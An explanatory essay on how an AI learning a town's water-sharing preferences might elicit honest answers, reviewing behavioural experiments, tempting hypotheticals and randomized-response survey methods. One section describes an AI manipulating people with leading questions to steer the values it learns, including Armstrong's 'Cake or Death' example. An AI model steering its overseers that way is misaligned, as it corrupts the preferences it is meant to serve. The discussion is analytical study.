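In their 2025 follow-up, Treiman and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the AI would learn to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to it themselves. They could have accepted every offer to teach the AI to accept unfair ones, and then made it unfair offers. But people in the study refused unfair offers, although accepting them would have paid better.

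In *Opting In?*, a study of consent forms, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether their choices would train an AI and whether to read about how this would affect future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it refused more unfair offers. In another experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one, and the two changed their behaviour by a similar amount.

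The readers in the first of these experiments chose to read, so they may have already cared more about fairness. Whatever the reason, a system that trains on everyone who clicks "agree" is mixing readers and non-readers, who behave differently. If the town's AI sends every household a leaflet about how it learns, there will probably be the same mixture, and a longer leaflet is unlikely to fix it.

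### Are the trainers misreporting?

These results may reflect misreporting. People may want the money but pretend to care about fairness when they know their choices will have an effect, either to look good or to steer the AI. Or they may be accurately reporting what they want from a system that will deal with other people. An AI should discount their preference for fairness if it is pretended, but has much less reason to do so if it is real.

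The design of the 2023 experiments gives the first reading some support. In every round, trainers saw a picture of a webcam with a line of text saying that the offer was being used to train AI. The picture was meant as a reminder, but it may also have made people feel watched, and the control group didn't see it. Appearing fair also cost participants little. Refusing $3 cost a participant 15 cents if the computer happened to pick that round and nothing otherwise, an average of well under one cent per refusal. Treiman and colleagues point to other experiments in which people accepted more unfair offers when more money was at stake, and they say that larger rewards might change their result.

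The 2026 experiments count somewhat against the idea that people were just performing for an audience. Participants who agreed to the training without reading about it knew that someone would use their choices, but knowing this didn't by itself make them play more fairly. It is harder to interpret why the change in behavior persisted after the training ended. It could be habit, as the researchers think, or people may have wanted to look consistent to experimenters who could still see their choices. An experiment that kept the AI training the same but varied whether anyone could link the choices to a person would help settle this and would be fairly easy to run.

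Selfish steering explains the results less well. People were as demanding on behalf of strangers as for themselves, and in the 2025 experiments they passed up the chance to teach the AI something that would have earned them more money. Some self-interest may remain through reciprocity, since people might train a fair AI for others in the hope that others will do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the later session, so that nobody can expect a favour in return.

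People can also steer an AI towards harm instead of fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman told WashU that other people "might have different agendas" from the players in the ultimatum game.

The remaining explanation is that participants wanted machines to be fair, though they may not have thought about it much. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives in the 2024 experiments. Kool suggested that telling people about the training might only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they might not have been thinking about the future at all. The 2025 results fit this view.

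Even someone who deliberately tries to steer the AI may still be reporting her preferences truthfully. Suppose a participant accepts any offer of $2 or more when no AI is learning, but holds out for $4 when one is. Her opinion of a $3 offer may not have changed. In an ordinary game, refusing it only punishes a mean partner. When an AI is learning, refusing may also make the AI fairer to other people, and she may think that is worth a few cents. Both thresholds would then reflect her true preferences, and an AI should use $2 to predict what she will accept in an ordinary game and $4 to make offers in a way she would approve of.

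The same confusion can arise with the reservoir question. If a household says no in order to teach the AI neighbourliness, its answer helps the AI decide what the rules should be. But to set the reserve, the AI needs to predict what households will do, and for that purpose the answer is wrong if the household would take the water.

The AI could ask each household separately what it would do and how the AI should treat households that take extra water. Someone who wants to make a point about neighbourliness could then make it in the second answer and be more candid in the first. This wouldn't help with a household that says no because it is afraid of getting a meter. No one has shown that the ultimatum game results carry over to a shared resource, either. Treiman and colleagues list the public goods game among those in which their finding still needs testing. In that laboratory game, which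 resembles the town's problem, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot.

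## Can a tempting hypothetical bring self-interest into the open?

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who finds a gold ring, known as the ring of Gyges, that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and argues that both would soon behave the same way.

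Glaucon wants Socrates to refute this, and Socrates eventually answers that a just person has good reason to stay just with or without the ring. Glaucon also predicts that if someone had the ring and never touched his neighbours' property, people would privately think him a fool but praise him to each other's faces, for fear of being wronged themselves. If Glaucon is right, a survey about the ring would get many false answers.

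The reservoir question is also a tempting hypothetical, an imagined scenario that offers a selfish gain, often with no risk of discovery, to see whether a person would take it. Unlike the experiments with coins and dice, which gave people a real chance to cheat unseen, a hypothetical only asks them to imagine the opportunity, so their answers may not match what they would do.

### Building the temptation

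Asking what people would do if no one could ever find out separates conscience from fear of being caught. A household that says it would leave the water alone while its neighbours are looking may only be afraid of them, but if it says the same when no one could ever find out, something else must be holding it back. The household has to accept the premise, though, and most people have known secrets to get out. "The meter is broken and the AI keeps no log" is probably easier to believe than "no one could ever find out", but it rules out fewer ways of being caught.

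Raising the gain helps to find a household's price, since a household that refuses £100 may accept £10,000, and the AI can offer larger imaginary sums without spending anything. An offer of £10,000 turns more households into takers, but it gives them no new reason to admit it. In the rule for when a household admits to being a taker, B is what the household gains from the AI's later decisions, and B stays the same however much imaginary water is on offer.

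The AI could make it less shameful to say yes by adding an excuse, such as that the reservoir is nearly full or that the household has had a hard year. But this changes the question, because a household might take water from a full reservoir but not from a low one. People also don't always use an excuse when they have one. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had people divide money with a stranger, knowing that there was only a 50% chance that their own decision would count. The researchers point out that this uncertainty could serve as "moral cover" for selfishness. Yet participants gave away about 42% of the money, compared with roughly 30% in earlier research.

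Another approach is to ask the household what its neighbours would do, in the hope that it will attribute to them a motive it won't admit to. Suppose takers guess that 60% of the town would take the water, and the rest guess 30%. With 400 takers, the average guess is 42%, close to the true 40%. But with only 200 takers and the same guesses, the average would still be 36%, well above the true 20%. The average depends mostly on what people believe about each other, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) asked 88 people whether others would hurt someone for money more or less readily in a real situation than in an imagined one. About 74% said less readily, but the experiment that followed found that people did so more readily.

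That experiment also tested the remaining ingredient, vivid detail.

### A ladder of temptations

The AI could ask about several sums instead of one and see how the number of yeses changes. Suppose 10% of households would take £10 worth of water, 20% would take £100 worth, 40% would take £1,000 worth and 60% would take £10,000 worth. In the first survey, three-quarters of takers concealed that they were takers. Suppose better wording has cut this to half for every sum.

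| Imagined gain | Households that would take it | Yeses if half of takers hide | Yeses if the share who hide is 20%, 40%, 60%, then 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| £100 | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| £1,000 | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| £10,000 | 60% | 30% | 15% |

If half of takers hide at every amount, the AI sees 5, 10, 20 and 30% say yes. These figures rise in the same proportions as the true ones, doubling from £10 to £100, doubling again to £1,000 and then increasing by half. But each is only half the true share of takers, and as with a single question, the AI can't correct this from the answers alone.

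The AI could calibrate the stated figures using one choice with real stakes. It could pick 200 households at random and fit each with an unmetered tap that gives £100 worth of water and then shuts off. It would measure only the total drawn by all 200, so it could truthfully promise that nobody would ever know which households had used theirs. If the total is £4,000 worth of water, 40 households took it, or 20%. Only 10% said they would, so the AI doubles every figure on the ladder and gets 10, 20, 40 and 60%.

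With only 200 households, the trial could easily give anything from about 15% to 25% by chance, even if the true figure is 20%. The corrected estimate for £1,000 would then lie somewhere between 30% and 50%, which is still much better than the raw answers.

The correction also assumes that the same share of takers hides at every step. The last column of the table shows what happens if more takers hide as the gain grows, perhaps because people are more ashamed of a large theft. The yeses level off and then dip slightly at £10,000, so the AI might conclude that nobody in the town has a price above £1,000. Based on a real choice at £100, it would now multiply the yeses by 20/12, or about 1.7, and estimate 27% at £1,000, where the truth is 40%, and 25% at £10,000, where the truth is 60%.

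People might also hide their self-interest less as the gain grows. Someone who would cheat the neighbours for £10 looks worse in some ways than someone who would do it for £10,000, since almost anybody might be tempted by £10,000. If 75% of those who would cheat hid it at £10 and only 25% did at £10,000, the share saying yes would rise eighteenfold, from 2.5% to 45%, while the true share rose only sixfold, from 10% to 60%.

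A second real choice at a different sum would show whether the hiding rate changes, but testing large sums is expensive. A trial with 200 households would use up about £4,000 worth of water at £100, £80,000 worth at £1,000 and £1.2 million worth at £10,000. The AI can afford to check its answers only near the low end of this range, and would have to guess at the high end.

### Imagined shocks and real ones

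FeldmanHall and colleagues compared an imagined temptation with a real one. In the real version, each participant met a stranger, felt a mild sample shock and received a £20 note. Over 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 a round to protect the stranger from painful electric shocks. Paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying nothing left it at full strength, and paying something in between weakened it. After each choice, a video showed the stranger's hand reacting. At the end, the computer multiplied whatever the participant had left by a random number up to ten, so someone who kept all £20 could end up with £200. The stranger was working for the experimenters, and the videos were prerecorded.

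In the imagined version, a different group read a short description of the situation and said whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it and let the other person be shocked.

The 20 people who faced the real choice all kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. The 26 who imagined it said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep any.

FeldmanHall and colleagues acknowledge one difference between the groups besides the money. They recruited the first group for a study of economic decisions, while the second group read about a psychology experiment involving shocks. The groups also had different proportions of men and women, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

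The form of the answer also differed, which may matter more. Those who imagined the choice seem to have answered a yes-or-no question, since their average of £1.53 and the spread that the paper reports are what one would get if two of the 26 said they would keep all £20 and the other 24 said they would keep nothing. Those who faced the real choice made 20 separate choices on a sliding scale. A person who wanted to keep £5 and spend £15 could do so in the real version but had no obvious way to say so in the imagined one. Someone who spent £19.50 in the real version would still count among the 100% who kept something, so the contrast between 100% and 7% probably exaggerates the gap. A difference of £11 out of £20 is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but its true size is uncertain.

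In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tested three more imagined versions, each closer to the real experiment. First, 63 people read a longer and more detailed description. Another 18 worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, knowing everything was imaginary. The last 15 also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, so only the money, the shocks and the video were missing. The amount people kept rose at each step, and in the last version it was almost the same as in the real experiment.

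Those 15 people had no money at stake and the experimenters could see their choices, yet they showed about as much self-interest as people who were hurting someone for cash. If concealment had caused the whole gap in the first study, meeting the stranger probably would not have removed it. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that a bare description leaves people to imagine the scene, and that the rule against hurting others comes to mind more easily than the temptation of the money.

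The samples are small, so the study could miss a difference of around £3 between a group of 15 and a group of 20. The move from a description to 20 rounds also introduced the sliding scale, so the form of the answer may explain some of the change at that step. Still, the longer description alone made a difference, even though it was also only text.

For the town, this suggests replacing the one-line question with a detailed scenario. Households would imagine that it is the third week of August, the lawn is brown, and the tap by the back door has no meter. On each of 20 evenings, they decide whether to turn it on. More households would probably admit that they'd take some water. The AI would still need to compare their answers with a real choice to tell whether the additional admissions were true.

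### Small sums and the word "hypothetical"

Brañas-Garza and colleagues used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with an anonymous partner who has no say. They recruited 1,195 people in the UK through an online platform and asked each to divide £1. About a third played for real money, a third had a one in ten chance of being paid, and a third were told the payment was hypothetical. Average giving was nearly identical in the three groups. Most people split the money equally, and about 10% kept all of it.

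Another 308 participants were asked to divide £5. Those playing for real money gave away £1.57 on average, while those in the hypothetical group gave £2.05. People with a one in ten chance of payment, worth only 50p on average, gave £2.12, much like the hypothetical group.

Apart from the sum, the two experiments differed in that they took place four years apart, the second group was about 12 years older on average, and the first group had completed tasks about risk and patience before the dictator game. But the hypothetical groups gave about the same share both times, and only the players with real money became more selfish. Brañas-Garza and colleagues therefore think that the larger sum caused the change, and that people treated £1 as too little to bother about.

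If so, this is a problem for the ladder. The gap between imagined and real choices was almost zero at £1 and about 10% of the money at £5. An AI that ran its one real trial at the bottom of the ladder might find no gap, conclude that the households were candid, and apply no correction at £1,000.

The researchers also checked whether people understood that there was no real money. They gave another 299 people a £5 dictator game with one of three wordings, all without real payment. Before deciding, each person said how likely it was that somebody would receive real money.

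| Wording | Average chance people gave of real payment | Share who expected no real payment | Average gift out of £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" the decision | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

Most people who saw the word "hypothetical" thought there was some chance that the payment was real. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since 295 of the 299 passed an attention check. People who were told plainly that the money wasn't real gave more than those who read "hypothetical", which fits the idea that generosity is easier when it is free. The group that read "imagine" fits this idea less well, because they were the most likely to expect real money but didn't give the least.

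A household in the town could misunderstand in the same way. If it reads "Would you take £1,000 worth of extra water?" and thinks there's a 30% chance that this is an offer, it may say yes because it would like the water, or no because it suspects a trap. The AI would do better to write "There is no extra water, and nobody is going to offer you any." But the clearer wording may lead the household to give an answer that makes it look better, since it can claim to be generous without giving anything up when it knows nothing is at stake.

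### When there is nothing to hide

What people say and what they do can differ even when nobody stands to gain anything, so a gap between the two doesn't necessarily show concealed selfishness. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) found such a gap in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the students pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice.

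Of the 192 students who faced a choice about whether to press a button that would harm one mouse to spare five, 16% left the button alone. Of 83 others who read a description of the choice, 34% said they would leave it alone. Nobody stood to gain money from either option, so hidden greed can't explain the difference.

Some of the 34% may still have been trying to look good. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge how they'd react because they have no experience of such situations, or that they may use an imagined dilemma to signal their virtue. They don't choose between these explanations. The students who faced the real choice said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. However, most also said they had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical made no difference to the results.

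Another finding from this study is weaker than it first looked. The students' answers to ten standard dilemmas predicted what they said they would do about imaginary mice but didn't predict what they did about real ones. Evans and Brandt pointed out that the difference between those two results was not itself statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues accepted this in a 2019 reply and said the study had been too small to settle the matter.

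A later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, made people the possible victims of real shocks. Each of 794 participants met three volunteers. Two were about to receive a painful shock, and the participant could spare them by giving it to the third. Participants had first answered the usual imaginary dilemmas, and this time their answers moderately predicted what they did. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

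The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain more fairly. Others gave reasons that the usual dilemmas leave out. One thought that the two volunteers at least had each other, while the third was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another didn't want to choose the victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

All of these people may have answered the first questionnaire honestly. In the room, they learned something it hadn't mentioned, such as who was sitting alone or who had already suffered. Likewise, a household might sincerely say it would leave the water, then change its mind when it sees the neighbours' sprinkler running in August. Another might say it would take the water, but when it goes to turn on the tap, keep thinking about the family with a new baby next door.

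The real trial on the ladder compares only what people said with what they did, so it corrects for hiding and honest misjudgement without distinguishing between them. That is an advantage if the AI only needs a number for the reserve, but a problem if the AI takes the whole gap between words and actions as proof of lying.

### The imagined secret is still a test

Although the imagined theft would stay secret, the person asking the question still learns the answer, so a household that sees the question as a test of character has just as much reason to hide its self-interest.

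One reply is that people often reveal their self-interest anyway. The 15 participants in the most realistic imagined version could have looked selfless by spending all £20 of their imaginary money, without losing any real money, but they kept most of it. However, they were volunteers in a Cambridge laboratory, and the person they might have hurt was a stranger. A household must live with its neighbours and with the AI's decisions for years after it answers.

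Another reply is that even when people shade every answer, the AI can learn from the differences between answers, as it does with the ladder, provided the shading doesn't vary with the temptation.

A third option is to make answering as safe as the imagined theft, for example by asking in a way that prevents even the AI from knowing what a particular household said. This is a separate technique that the AI could combine with a tempting question.

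### Questions that create their own answers

An AI seeking more candid answers might keep making a hypothetical offer more tempting until people say yes, but at some point the offer will be creating self-interest rather than revealing it.

Suppose the AI tries a leading question: "Most people in your position would take what they need. With no meter and a full reservoir, you would too, wouldn't you?" Say that 90% of takers now agree, but so do 30% of the households that would have left the water alone. The AI gets 360 true yeses and 180 false ones, so a third of the 540 are false. The plain question produced only 100 yeses, all of them true.

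The two questions can be useful together if the AI asks them of different, randomly chosen households and scales up the results to the whole town. The plain question gives a minimum of 100 takers if nobody falsely says yes. The leading question gives a maximum of 540 if at least as many people falsely say yes as falsely say no. The true figure of 400 lies within this wide range, which shows how much the wording matters.

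An AI with a stake in the answer has a reason to ask leading questions. Suppose it can either sell the town's spare water or store it. It scores 3 points for selling if the town wants that and 1 point for storing if the town prefers that, and it thinks the two are equally likely. If it asks plainly and follows the answer, it can expect 2 points on average. But if it counts whatever the town says as what the town wants, it can get 3 by manipulating the town with a question worded so that the answer is always "sell".

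*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out the conditions under which an agent that learns its values from people may try to steer what they teach it. The agent has a motive to do so because it already has values, and these can conflict with learning new ones. In an extreme thought experiment called "Cake or Death", an AI doesn't know whether people value cake or death. People answer "cake" if it asks a dull question, but "death" if the question is seductive enough. An AI that assumes people are rational can explain both answers by concluding that people value death in worlds where someone has asked the seductive question, and cake in all others. No behaviour contradicts this conclusion. If death is easier to supply, the AI will ask the seductive question and then start killing people.

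Adding the question to the AI's list of its own actions doesn't help, because the AI can always describe the sound of the question as part of the world that people have preferences about. The AI has to know that people are suggestible and have some principle for deciding which of their answers to discount.

Bayes' rule supplies part of such a principle. If takers and non-takers would both answer yes to a question, a yes carries no information, and the AI shouldn't change its estimate. More generally, an AI that reasons correctly can't expect a question to move its estimate in a direction it likes. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Without such a design, the town could have somebody else settle the question's wording before the AI knows which answer would suit it.

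Bayes' rule won't help if the AI has the wrong figures for how takers and non-takers respond to each wording, and those figures are hard to get. A leading question can also make a family consider taking the water when it had never thought of doing so. If the AI then offers this family a real unmetered tap, the family may use it, and the trial will seem to confirm an answer that the question created. So the AI should run its real trials with households that haven't yet heard the question.

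### How often can the AI ask?

Work on value learning includes a more cautious kind of question, the one-step hypothetical. It is short, doesn't put the person in an unusual state of mind, and is meant to elicit an attitude they more or less already have, without a long chain of reasoning. The aim is to stay as close as possible to what the person thought before the AI was involved.

Suppose someone is putting a price on a small violin. The price might depend on the time of day and on whether the questioner mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. Ideally, the AI would know how the person would answer each version of the question if it were the first one they heard. It could then tell whether their response to "handmade" reflects a strong preference or a passing warm feeling. In practice, it can ask once or perhaps twice. After that, the person's attitude to the violin has changed,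 and their answers partly reflect the earlier questions.

On the temptation ladder, the AI asks each household four times. A household that says no at £10 to look decent may feel bound to say no at £100. If the AI starts at £10,000 instead, £10 will seem trivial by comparison. To avoid this, the AI could ask each household about only one sum, chosen at random, so that 250 households answer about each sum. If half of those who would take the money hide it, the AI should get about 13, 25, 50 and 75 yeses as the sums rise. The yes rate at the largest sum would then be 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The AI would no longer learn the sum at which a particular household gives in, but it doesn't need to know that to set the reserve.

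The dictator games may contain an example of this kind of interference. In two experiments, people divided £5 under instructions that included the word "hypothetical". They gave £2.05 on average in one experiment and £1.64 in the other, which was the experiment on wording. People in the wording experiment had just answered a question about how likely the money was to be real, which may have led them to think about money. This is only a possible explanation, because the samples were different and the instructions may not have matched exactly.

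The first answer may not always be the better one. People usually think more clearly about a question the second time, so a household that changes its no to a yes after a week may have admitted something to itself. It may also have picked up on the AI's hints, and we can't tell which from the changed answer alone.

An AI with a good enough model of a household could use it to predict the household's answers instead of asking. It could then test every sum, in every order, without influencing the household. But if it had built the model from what people say, it would predict the same respectable answers, and the 300 concealers would be as hard to find as before.

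The one-step approach also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, because people's ordinary ideas may be unreliable there. Perfect secrecy and £10,000 worth of free water are both extreme, so answers at the top of the ladder get less weight, and that is also where the AI can least afford a real trial. A smaller temptation might work better, such as £40 worth of water and a broken meter. Most households can picture that, and a few have probably experienced it.

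## Can questions be asked so that an honest answer is safe?

A household knows that the AI will see its answer, however tempting the question. The AI could make the answers anonymous by taking the names off the forms, so that nobody can link an answer to a household. A confidential answer still has a name on it, which the AI promises not to disclose. Anonymity is the stronger protection, but it can fail in a small town. If the form also asks about garden size and number of children, those details may be enough to identify one household among 1,000.

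Removing the human interviewer also helps, but only partly. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study in which Kreuter and colleagues asked university alumni about poor academic results and checked their answers against the university's records. Alumni falsely denied poor results most often to a telephone interviewer. They did so less often to an automated voice or an online form, but the rate was still high.

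### Warner's spinner

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way to keep even the questioner from knowing what an answer means. In the town, each household would get a spinner with 70% of its face marked "I would take the water" and 30% marked "I would not take the water". The household would spin it out of the AI's sight, then say yes if the statement the spinner lands on is true of the household and no if it isn't, without saying which statement came up.

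A yes may come from a taker whose spinner landed on the first statement, or from a household that would leave the water alone and whose spinner landed on the second. The AI can't tell which, but it knows how often each should happen. Let π be the share of takers, λ the share of households that say yes, and p the chance that the spinner lands on "I would take the water" (here p has nothing to do with leaks). Then

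λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

and solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

In the town, about 280 of the 400 takers say yes, and so do about 180 of the other 600 households. That makes 460 yeses, so λ is 0.46 and the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 40%.

The spinners won't land in exactly these proportions. For 1,000 people drawn at random from a large population, the spinner estimate has a standard error (roughly the size of a typical miss) of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for honest direct answers. The town's AI asks every household, so only the spinners add error, and the spinner estimate's standard error falls slightly to 3.6 points. The direct question missed by 30 points because so many takers lied. If everyone follows the spinner, it gives the better estimate whenever more than about 36 of the 400 takers would lie to a direct question.

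### The price of protection

A yes still raises the chance that a household is a taker. At p = 0.7, 280 of the 460 yeses come from takers, so the chance rises from 40% to 61%. Moving p closer to a half protects households better but makes the AI's estimate worse.

| Chance that the spinner lands on "I would take the water" | Chance that a yes comes from a taker | Standard error with 1,000 people |
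|---|---|---|
| 100% (a direct question) | 100% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 86% | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 73% | 2.6 points |
| 70% | 61% | 3.9 points |
| 60% | 50% | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 40% | No estimate possible |

Warner describes this as moving the burden of cooperation from the respondent to the questioner. At p = 0.7, the questioner needs about six and a half times as many respondents to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question.

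Computer scientists later generalized this guarantee as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. With this spinner, a taker is about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as likely to say yes as a non-taker. In differential privacy, the limit is written as the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.85.

The formula works only if people follow the spinner's instructions. Suppose 100 of the 400 takers don't trust it and say no whatever comes up. The AI gets about 70 fewer yeses, and its estimate drops from 40% to 22.5%. Households with nothing to hide can also lower the estimate by refusing to say yes when the spinner requires it. If 100 of them always say no, while all the takers follow the spinner, the estimate drops to 32.5%.

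Later versions are meant to make the task feel more natural. In forced response, the random device determines whether a person answers truthfully or gives an assigned yes or no. In the unrelated-question version, it determines whether they answer the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in an even-numbered year.

### Lists and paired questions

In a list experiment, people report only how many items on a list apply to them. The AI would randomly split the town's 1,000 households into two equal groups. The first group would see four statements: they have a garden, they own a water butt, they had a burst pipe last year, and they have read the drought leaflet. The second group would see the same four statements plus a fifth, that they would take the extra water if no one could ever find out. If the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and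 the second reports 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means 40% would take the water.

A household that reports five has admitted everything, so the designer should choose statements that are rarely all true together.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. The ordinary items on the list included reading a newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign. The extra item was receiving money from a party or politician for one group, and voting for someone because of the money for another. The list and a direct question gave similar figures for receiving money, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for voting because of it. People therefore seem to have been more willing to admit taking the money than selling their vote.

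Lists are even less precise than spinners. With the typical values Blair and colleagues report, the town's list would have a standard error of about 5.8 points. They calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question asked of 2,000.

In the crosswise model, the AI asks two questions at once: would you take the water, and was your mother born in January, February or March? The person says only whether the two answers are the same or different, so the method needs no spinner or second group. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so about 100 of the 400 takers would say "same" because both their answers are yes. About 450 of the other 600 households would also say "same" because both their answers are no. Warner's formula works here with 0.25 as p and the share who say "same" as λ, giving (0.55 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 40%. Neither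 "same" nor "different" looks safer, so a nervous household can't protect itself by always saying no.

### Do people admit more?

Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on topics where researchers expected people to misreport. After the corrections in the paper's *Errata*, the list estimates averaged 3.5 points higher than those from direct questions where researchers expected people to hide something, and 8.4 points higher for vote buying. Direct questions overstated support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points, which fits Kuran's theory of preference falsification. But the lists showed no more racial prejudice than direct questions did, which surprised the researchers. These gaps are small compared with the 30 points that the town's takers hid. The town may be an extreme case, or the lists may have uncovered only part of what people were hiding.

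Results for the crosswise model look similar. Schnell and Thomas's *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* found an average gain of about 4.9 points over direct questions across 141 survey items. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, a review of 45 studies by Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), found a larger gain for more sensitive questions. Results for randomized response are more mixed. Höglinger and Jann cite a meta-analysis of research up to 2000 that found it did better than direct questions on average, but most of the newer online studies they cite found no gain or a change in the wrong direction.

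These comparisons mostly assume that a higher figure means more honest answers. To test that, researchers need to know who has something to admit. Höglinger and Jann gave about 6,000 people recruited online a chance to cheat at dice for $2, then asked whether they had been honest. In one game, players silently predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. More players claimed to have won than luck would produce, and the researchers used the excess to estimate that about 25% of players had cheated.

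When asked directly, 10% of the cheats admitted cheating. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated-question version reached 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the crosswise model, nearly 30% admitted it, but the method also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. The 10.7% comes from players who claimed no win. They had no reason to cheat, so any cheating the formula found among them had to be an error.

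If the town's households behaved like these players, the crosswise model would correctly count about 120 of the 400 takers and wrongly add about 64 of the other 600. Its estimate of 18% would be closer to the true 40% than the 10% from the direct question, but about a third of the households it counted as takers would be innocent.

In the other game, the computer recorded the rolls, and players could guess that it did. Only about 5% cheated, and about 70% of those admitted it when asked directly. The direct question gave roughly the right figure for the share of players who cheated, while the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 percentage points. Forced response produced a slightly negative estimate, a sign that people had ignored the instructions.

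The researchers told everyone that their answers wouldn't affect their pay, yet 90% of the cheats in the first game denied cheating. Perhaps they didn't believe the promise or didn't want to call themselves cheats. Some may have thought they had won, for example because they rolled several times and didn't realise that only the first roll counted.

### Confessions from the innocent

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, used a simple way to detect false confessions: they asked 1,685 members of a German survey panel about things almost none of them could have experienced. When asked directly, nobody said they had received a donated organ, and two people said they had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive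 Question Research*, repeated the test in 2019 with German students and a Swiss panel, and got crosswise estimates between 5.2% and 14.7% for traits that practically nobody had.

One cause was haste. In the Swiss panel, 58% of the people who received the crosswise questions spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions. Fewer than 5% admitted to clicking at random. The harmless questions were another cause. The researchers expected 84.5% of people to say that their mother's house number began with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% of the Swiss respondents did. When Wolter and Diekmann used the real proportions in the formula, the rate of false confessions in the student survey was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the Swiss survey, the rate fell but false confessions didn't disappear.

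List experiments did better in the same surveys, with no significant false positives in five of six tests. But they can still produce false positives: Wolter and Diekmann cite one in which an estimated 12% of respondents had received a dinner invitation from the prime minister of Singapore.

People who answer at random say "same" half the time, so the formula counts half of them as takers. This inflates the estimate most when the motive is rare. If 16% of people answer at random, a true rate of zero is estimated as 8%, but a true rate of 40% is estimated as about 42%.

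Households that click at random can also make a method look successful when it has failed. Suppose three-quarters of the town's takers still hide under the crosswise model, so the estimate from careful households is 10%. If 30% of all households click at random, the estimate rises to 22%. A researcher would think the method had more than doubled admissions, though nobody had become more honest. To check for this, the AI could include a question about donated organs and treat any yeses as a measure of carelessness.

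The crosswise model has defenders. In a study of 1,946 students, *Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021), instructions to "fake good" badly distorted the answers to a direct question about a traffic offence but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, argue that random answers don't account for the method's better results. The method may well be hard to fake but still count some innocent people as guilty. It could be good enough for the reservoir, where takers are common, but it would be a poor way to find out whether 2% of households would poison the water.

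### Would people tell a machine?

People might find it easier to admit things to an AI, even without a randomizing device such as a spinner or a question about birthdays. An AI can also interview enough people for a large survey. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 people about their visions for AI.

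In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI conducted two rounds of surveys that included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable discussing these topics with an AI as with a person, but only six people in the second round, and none in the first, said they were more comfortable with the AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive topics on which people might want to impress a human.

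Shame may matter more than general comfort. MIT Sloan describes three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which people chose between human and AI advisers of similar competence. Most preferred the human, but the preference reversed when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. But *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people disclosed more personal information to a chatbot when they thought it was human. The two findings may be compatible, since people have reason to seek out a human when they want sympathy and to avoid one when they are ashamed.

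People may also say more to an AI without admitting anything they would rather hide. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 US adults, some of whom discussed immigration or tariffs with a chatbot while others filled in a standard survey. The chatbot, which could ask up to three follow-up questions, got more information than the survey, but few people feel they need to hide their opinion on tariffs.

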